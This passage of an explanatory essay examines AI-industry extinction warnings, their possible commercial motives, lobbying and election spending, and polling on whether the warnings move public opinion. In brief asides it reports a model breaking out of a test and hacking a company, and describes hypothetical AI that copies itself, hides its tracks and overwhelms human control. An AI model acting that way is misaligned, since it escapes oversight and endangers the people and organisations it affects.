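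The staff numbers are the weak part because LinkedIn relies on people's own profiles, so it can include people who have left and miss people who never made a profile. The Google figure has a bigger problem because thezvi takes the 10,219 to be DeepMind's staff, but anyone at Google could sign, and the signers include a security chief from Google Cloud. Google as a whole has well over 150,000 employees, so the share who signed would be around 0.1%. Trask gives no share for Meta, which had 62 signers on the first day.

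Anthropic's lead is too large for these errors to explain. OpenAI would match Anthropic's share only if it had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. The order of OpenAI and Google is less certain.

A higher share of signers at a company does not necessarily mean that its researchers are more worried. Anthropic's signers include recruiters and salespeople, and its chief executive and several founders had signed, so employees had little to fear from adding their names. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy, or never seen the text. Participation also differed by seniority. The overall share was 4%, but thezvi observed that a much larger proportion of the best-known staff signed.

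### From "pause" to "pace"

The word "pause" had a bad reputation by the time the employees wrote their statement. In October 2025 thezvi complained that opponents had spent years using the 2023 letter as a "club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted a pause. He had declined to sign the letter, and though he was glad at first that it existed, he later called that reaction a mistake.

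A "pause" means stopping, while "pace" implies only that somebody controls the speed. An engineer who thinks AI should keep going for now can therefore sign the same statement as someone who wants to slow down immediately. The word also suited the companies. OpenAI wrote in its endorsement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to "pace the rate of AI advancement", and Altman told reporters about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

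Not everyone who signed was sure what it meant. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, commented that "much more clarity will be needed" on this point. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down means redirecting more of the industry's abilities towards safety, not doing less research and development. Gao, by contrast, wants to slow the race itself. The signers have not settled whether the tools should limit the computing power used for training, the use of AI in research, or something else, so a government that agreed to help would have to decide.

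### What short texts leave out

Critics complained in 2023 that the CAIS sentence didn't call for any specific action. Bicheno (2023), in *AI leaders publish desultory public statement addressing ‘risk of extinction’*, found it hard to see the point and asked whether "mitigating" the risk just meant making extinction a bit less likely. He noted that the wording didn't imply a pause, which didn't surprise him because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, a professor of AI argued that such wording was bound to cause alarm and that its authors should have explained their concerns.

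Hendrycks hoped the sentence would inspire more thought about policies. That is a reasonable aim for a first statement, but it leaves the hardest work to other people. A company can also support the sentence without changing its plans.

*Pacing the Frontier* does contain a request, but Nate Soares had a different complaint about it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. He went through the statement clause by clause, and thezvi published his criticisms with replies.

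Soares was glad the statement existed, thought the passage on automated research was solid, and praised the clear request for help. But he found the opening far too gentle. The signers begin by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". According to Soares, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. thezvi agreed that the opening sentence was the softest and wished it had been stronger.

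Soares's most important criticism is of the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of models that break out of a test and hack a company, as OpenAI's had just done. Signers may be thinking of AI systems that copy themselves, hide their tracks and eventually build so many factories and data centres that humans cannot survive. Both groups can agree that society may need time while having very different dangers in mind. Soares adds that the references to security measures and oversight make the problem seem manageable by ordinary means, when he thinks neither would contain a rapidly self-improving superintelligence.

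thezvi replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and that this was the right choice. People could sign without accepting a particular account of the danger. He read the references to security and oversight more kindly, as necessary steps that nobody had called sufficient. Soares wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi preferred that sentence too, but believed that "stop" would have lost many signatures. In his view the drafters had reached the limit of the trade-off, where they could not say more without losing people.

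This is a judgement rather than a finding, because nobody showed alternative drafts to the same employees. The superintelligence statement did not attract company heads, which offers some support, but the comparison is imperfect because nine months of progress and the Hugging Face break-in came between the two texts.

The personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier* are better evidence. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Dawn Song of Meta calls deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need. The three would probably not all sign a statement that included the word "stop".

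Other signers would have gone much further. David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls trying to build AI smarter than humans, with no known way to control it, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". The ambiguity kept these people on the same list, according to thezvi, but Soares fears that people who read only the shared text will miss how frightened some of the signers are.

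### What a signature proves

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the CAIS sentence in 2023. Two days after its release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and took the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same group of serious problems. He then saw headlines announcing that experts feared extinction. Schneier admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

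His case is unusual because he misread the text, and most signers presumably noticed the word "extinction". But a careful reader could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely, since even a small chance of it might deserve priority. Three critics whom Schneier quotes, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, believed that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a major scientific advance, but readers could not tell from the list of names whether this was true.

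How much a signature shows about the signer's beliefs depends on who else would have signed. Suppose there are 1,000 experts, half of whom seriously fear extinction and half of whom just think AI deserves more attention. A vague sentence might attract 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, for a total of 600 signatures, two-thirds of them from people who fear extinction. A blunter sentence might attract 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, for a total of 325 signatures, 92% of them from people who fear extinction. The organisers would get almost half as many signatures with the blunter sentence, but each would be much better evidence of what the signer believes.

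The safest conclusion from a vague statement is that its signers accept its mildest reasonable interpretation. For *Pacing the Frontier*, that means they think a dangerous acceleration is possible and worth preparing for. Signing does not show that they expect a catastrophe or want anyone to slow down now. Personal comments can show more, but few signers left one.

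## Do executives' warnings serve their companies?

An executive can believe a warning and also profit from it. Critics have suggested four ways warnings might help the signers' companies: as advertising, as a route to rules that hurt rivals, as a distraction from present harms, and as legal or political protection. These suspicions aren't always consistent with each other. For example, a warning meant to burden rivals helps the company only once a law passes, which isn't necessary for impressing customers.

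### Marketing

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI. Quartz thought it also read as "a positioning statement" that pitched Anthropic as the only company "worrying out loud" about a technology it was racing to sell. Quartz accepted that Amodei might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot, Claude, the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since AI companies update their products often.

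Anthropic's pitch to investors is more informative. In October 2026 it applied to sell shares to the public for the first time, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions its commitment to AI safety. Ortutay's Associated Press story (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes AI's enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. Anthropic also uses its reputation for caution to attract business customers.

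Selling caution is different from advertising danger. A bank may prefer a careful supplier because it expects fewer accidents, not because the product might end civilisation. If danger itself sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to dwell on it in its S-1 filing. But Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), argues that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and tries to sound like a normal company. He takes extinction very seriously, so he would notice an understatement that other readers might miss. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, considered the same pages the wildest risk disclosures in the history of share offerings.

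### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic two years later.

The suspicion arises because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. If a safety test costs $5 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank may have to close. Rules can also be especially hard on developers of open models, who let anyone download and change the weights and can't control what people do with them. LeCun had his own interest here, since Meta released its models this way.

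Amodei's proposals show how hard it is to separate safety from commercial advantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for compulsory outside testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The threshold would spare most small developers, but the plan would suit Anthropic's closed models better than an open rival's, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. That is also a safety problem if the model is dangerous, so someone with no stake in Anthropic could make the same proposal.

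### Distraction from present harms

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied at the end of March 2023 that the letter directed attention to imaginary future minds and away from harms that companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose what their systems were trained on and be accountable for what those systems produced.

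The letter that prompted this criticism fits it less well than the CAIS sentence does. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, and most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec reached worried more about such things than about an apocalypse. The CAIS sentence, which the lab heads did sign, mentions only extinction. But the criticism holds only if warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms, and survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later found that they did not.

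In his more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also discusses more immediate harms at length, namely job losses and surveillance, and suggests that AI companies might pay taxes to fund a basic income. A newer complaint is that companies tell investors more about AI's risks than they tell the public. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to the rest of society, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

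### Legal and political protection

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Item 105, a rule reprinted in the National Law Review, requires the company to discuss the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. Investors who lose money can sue over a material fact that the company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to omit very little.

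Meredith Ervine, who writes about securities law, described this protective purpose in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (2026), eight months before Anthropic filed. She asked, half joking, who would be left to sue after an extinction. But because the heads of these companies had publicly speculated about extinction, she thought it would be strange to tell investors that AI could transform the world for the better without mentioning that it could also end the world. She expected companies to present the problem as harm to their reputation.

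Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Yet many of the warnings end by describing damage to the business. One that Ortutay quotes describes models improving faster than Anthropic can make them safe, and lists safety incidents, government intervention and a worse reputation as the consequences.

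The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Mills counts 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of the quantum computing company Quantinuum. The SEC had hoped for shorter lists when it adopted its *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The section's length is therefore a poor measure of how worried Anthropic is.

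The need for protection can't explain why Anthropic's leaders began issuing warnings years before the company had any public shareholders. Those earlier warnings have made its legal position more awkward. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10% (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*). The State of AI, a little-known outlet, pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger in its filing, one of its senior safety researchers would be on record contradicting it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a similar risk for the whole industry. New state laws require AI companies to publish safety reports, and a company whose reports don't match what it tells investors could face claims under both AI law and securities law.

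It is harder to tell whether warnings protect a company politically. After a disaster, a company that warned about it can say that it asked for rules and nobody listened. However, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions had attracted criticism from influential politicians, and that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. The company still expects to keep speaking out.

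Anthropic listed these risks itself, and it had legal reasons to list as many as it could. Its most serious dispute with the government began when it refused the Pentagon's terms. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal was expensive, but it is evidence of Anthropic's views on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not on extinction.

### Replies to the suspicions

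Many signers have no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio is a professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Their signatures are evidence against the idea that the warnings are all advertising, though an executive could still use academics' sincere fears for commercial gain.

Some executives were also worried about AI before they founded AI companies. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021. But both men later recruited staff and raised money for companies that promised to handle the danger well, so a belief that began sincerely may have become more convenient for them over the years.

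A warning can be correct whatever the executive's motive. Smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Test results and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are much better evidence of how dangerous AI is than a guess about Altman's state of mind. Motive matters more when outsiders can't check the facts, or when an executive proposes a particular rule and others have to decide whether to trust its design.

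### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it requires no sacrifice or commitment from the sender. A chief executive can sign a one-sentence warning out of fear of extinction or only for the publicity. A "costly signal" is an act that shows sincerity because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person would not make.

Suppose that favourable publicity from a warning is worth 3 to any AI company. Backing a strict safety law costs 5. A company that fears a catastrophe values the extra safety at 6, and one that doesn't fear it values the safety at 0. (The numbers are invented.)

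- If they only issue a warning, both companies gain 3, so both do it, and the warning tells an observer nothing.
- If they also back the law, the worried company gets 3 + 6 − 5 = 4 and the other gets 3 + 0 − 5 = −2. Only the worried company does better than the 3 it would get from a warning alone, so only that company backs the law, and its support means something.
- If the law would also cripple a competitor, which is worth 6 to either company, the totals rise to 10 and 4. Both back the law, and their support no longer tells an observer which of them is worried.

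The last case is why the capture suspicion matters so much. Support for regulation is good evidence of sincerity only if the rule hurts the supporter at least as much as it hurts competitors. The two motives lead to different expectations about lobbying:

| | If the company is sincere | If it is only self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules for its own models | Supports them, even at a disadvantage | Supports them only if rivals suffer more |
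| Liability for a catastrophe | Accepts it | Seeks a shield |
| Private lobbying | Matches the public warnings | Weakens the rules it praises in public |
| Election money | Goes to candidates who want safety rules | Goes to candidates who oppose costly rules |

A company's position on a single bill rarely shows whether its executives' warnings are sincere. A sincere company may oppose a bill because it is badly written, and a cynical one may support a mild bill to head off a harsher one.

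### Lobbying in Brussels, California and Illinois

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. A month later Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In a September 2022 document, OpenAI had told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a label that brings heavy obligations. The text that the European Parliament approved included several changes OpenAI wanted. Altman had also said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

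OpenAI's lobbying could have an innocent explanation. The European category mainly covered uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and GPT-3 was not considered an extinction risk. The lobbying document also predates the extinction statement by eight months. Still, OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models while resisting rules on the ones it was selling, as a self-interested company would.

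California offered a clearer test in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and face lawsuits from the state if one caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was likely to fall under it.

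Because of its price threshold, the bill applied to large companies but not to most start-ups, and the large companies mostly opposed it. Their opposition fits ordinary self-interest, but not the suspicion of regulatory capture, which is that they were using fear to obtain strict regulation.

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the far weaker SB 53 a year later. Lansing omits that Anthropic's view of SB 1047 became more favorable. In July 2024 the company declined to support the bill unless legislators changed it. They made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

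One of those changes is hard to reconcile with a fear of extinction. Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, rather than for poor safety practices beforehand. Punishing companies afterwards is reasonable for a chemical spill but useless if nobody survives. Amodei's defence, which he repeats in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He now says the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

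Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California transparency law, in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse the law and had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. Amodei says Anthropic also supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. The difference between the two companies is small, because Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 required and gave up little by supporting it.

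OpenAI and Anthropic differed over an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit AI developers' liability for disasters involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI backed it, according to Landes, in *OpenAI Is Backing a Bill to Shield AI Companies*. Anthropic opposed it, though the source for this is only a web forum post by a user called Sora. Backing the bill is in OpenAI's own interest, but a company has little reason to seek protection from lawsuits over mass deaths unless it, or its lawyers, think such lawsuits are possible. OpenAI may therefore believe its warnings and still want somebody else to bear the cost of a disaster.

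### Money in elections

People in the industry have also spent heavily on American elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose those who might hold it back. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the group's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

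The largest donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the same amount (Sludge (2026)). Meta, whose leaders had signed none of the 2023 warnings, set up its own political groups in 2025 to help state candidates who favoured the industry.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A spokesman said the money was only for educating the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the related Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, so some OpenAI employees helped pay to oppose a campaign that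 the company's president was funding.

The two networks backed opposing sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety bill. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from safety groups in his favour and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), put the total at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries nationwide. Fortune's figure may be higher because it included other groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who said on election night that he would not take his cues from either company.

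Leading the Future then mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In November, most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending in competitive races went to losing candidates.

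The companies' leaders differ more in their donations than in their statements. Altman and Amodei both signed the sentence on extinction, but OpenAI's president, Brockman, paid to defeat the author of a safety law, while Amodei gave to the network that supported that author. Brockman's money was his own, not OpenAI's, so it is weaker evidence about the company than a corporate donation would be. Anthropic gave $20 million as a company, though not for campaigning, and that is a small sum for it. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which works out to $20 million in under three hours.

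### Where the record fits both readings

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has pushed for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He commits the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, and asks governments to make its competitors do the same. He would make the same request whether he sincerely wanted everyone to be safer without careful companies losing out, or wanted his rivals to carry a burden that Anthropic has already accepted.

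The same is true of his support for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He argues that the restrictions keep a dangerous technology from authoritarian governments, and they also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic's plans for automated AI research are harder to reconcile with the view that its executives' warnings are sincere. Amodei writes that companies must pursue such research "very carefully, if at all". Yet Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's S-1 filing that automated research is the company's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. This behavior is consistent with a sincere executive in a prisoner's dilemma, but also with one who never meant to slow down. Mowshowitz also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unilaterally. A month later, however, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training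 its next model by at least six weeks, which costs it more than signing a statement.

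## Do the warnings change public opinion?

People who have just read warnings about extinction become slightly more worried about it, and they don't seem to care less about the harms AI already causes. The evidence that warnings lead anyone to act is much weaker. The effect of any one statement is also hard to isolate, because the public was hearing a lot of other news about AI at the same time.

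### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

The largest experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, run in February, May and June 2024. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

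Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms, others read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

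The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the 0.31-point rise was not statistically significant.

The next table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms. The p-value is roughly the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

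| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

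The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since failing to find a consistent effect doesn't prove that there is none. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they answered straight after reading. Nobody checked whether their increased worry lasted a week.

The experiments also tested only individuals, while critics often worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the results leave open whether extinction talk affects funding or regulators' attention. Extinction talk could divert funding even if people continue to worry about other problems, because a grant given to one project can't also go to another.

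### Reactions to the CAIS sentence

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the CAIS sentence on extinction to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up on why people disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

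Agreement doesn't show that the sentence persuaded anyone, because these people might have agreed with it a month earlier. A better clue is the change in worry about AI's effects on daily life, which the organisation had also asked about in its April survey of 2,444 adults. From April to June, the share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, while the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. If one person were picked at random from each survey, the June person would have a 52% chance of being the more worried of the two, where 50% would mean no change.

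Worry about AI barely changed over the seven weeks in which the CAIS statement came out. The small shift may have been due to chance or to other news, such as Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May. But the survey question was about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument can have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys taken before and after the event. About 180 people came,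 and 89 completed both surveys.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range in their calculations. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th when they are ordered from lowest to highest. If that answer moves from the 40–60% range to the next one up, the median rises by 20 points, even if hardly anyone else has changed their mind.

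Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views, but the audience was already far more worried than most people. Soares was the speaker and an author of the study, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to give the answers the speaker wanted. A single sentence in the news is also much less persuasive than an evening's discussion.

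Kestin and Soares also asked people whether they agreed with the CAIS sentence, and list results from two other surveys that used the same wording.

| Who answered | When | Agreed with the CAIS sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% |
| US voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| Harvard event audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
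| Harvard event audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

The groups are so different that the figures mostly reflect who was asked, so they aren't good evidence of a trend.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The organisers of the main statements worked hard to get famous signers. To test whether the names make a difference, researchers could show the same sentence to three groups, with Hinton's name, Sam Altman's name or no name. None of the experiments described here did this.

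*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports an experiment on AI experts rather than the general public. Each expert was randomly assigned one of four readings: a text by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. The experts liked Russell's text best, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect on their views. Because each reading had a different author, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the content. The sample was also small, and only 87 people continued past the reading.

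*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll from late September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust might lead people to dismiss an executive's warning as advertising. It might also make the warning more striking, because they would expect an executive to defend the product. The poll didn't measure either effect.

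### From worry to action

Extinction warnings might increase worry without getting anyone to sign a petition or call a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would be most likely to get people to take such actions. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

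Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, it was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the worst theme in every group.

This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how much any of them would achieve. If a message about jobs would get 12% of people to contact a politician and one about extinction would get 10%, the extinction message could lose nearly every round despite being almost as effective. People were also predicting their own behaviour, which is much easier than acting. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone might say about extinction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist was enough to lower the ranking of the whole mental health theme.

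Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They acknowledge they haven't tested these explanations for AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people may respond more to a catastrophe they can picture.

Their paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS sentence came out in May 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had been using a chatbot. Google Trends scales its figures to the highest peak on the chart, so one very large spike can make everything else look flat. Even so, the CAIS sentence evidently did not lead large numbers of people to search for information about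 regulation.

People from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State wrote the paper to help mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But the results do support the strategy they recommend, which is to start with jobs and children and build towards rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

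Voters also give AI low priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely put other issues first. "Don't care" is too harsh, since someone can worry about AI and still worry more about paying the rent, but politicians will probably hear more from these voters about their other concerns.

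Worry may still affect which policies people accept. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 national survey that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some of it. This is only a correlation, and supporting a ban in a survey takes little effort. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to real action, but the main text of their article doesn't give the result.

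### Polls that kept the same question

Polls can track opinion for much longer than experiments can, but only if the question stays the same. In April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

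| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The later figures come from YouGov (2023), a 2024 YouGov poll, a MarketingProfs report on another YouGov poll, and YouGov (2025). Concern fell for more than a year and a half after the pause letter, a period in which the CAIS sentence was also published, and then recovered. The June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's margin was similar, the margin on the difference between them would be nearly 6 points, so the 6-point rise barely exceeds what chance could easily explain.

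Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the start of August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every poll since, up to June 2026.

The timing of the polls doesn't show whether the pause letter or the CAIS sentence changed public opinion. Both appeared during Pew's 14-point rise, but the CAIS sentence also coincided with a fall in YouGov's figures. Other events could also explain Pew's rise. ChatGPT had been out for only about two weeks when Pew ran its December poll, millions of people tried it over the following months, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Measuring a statement's effect would require a similar group of Americans who lived through the same events but never heard of the statement.

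The trend has also split along political lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, it was 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. Both groups could read the same statements, so any effect the warnings had must have depended heavily on who read them.

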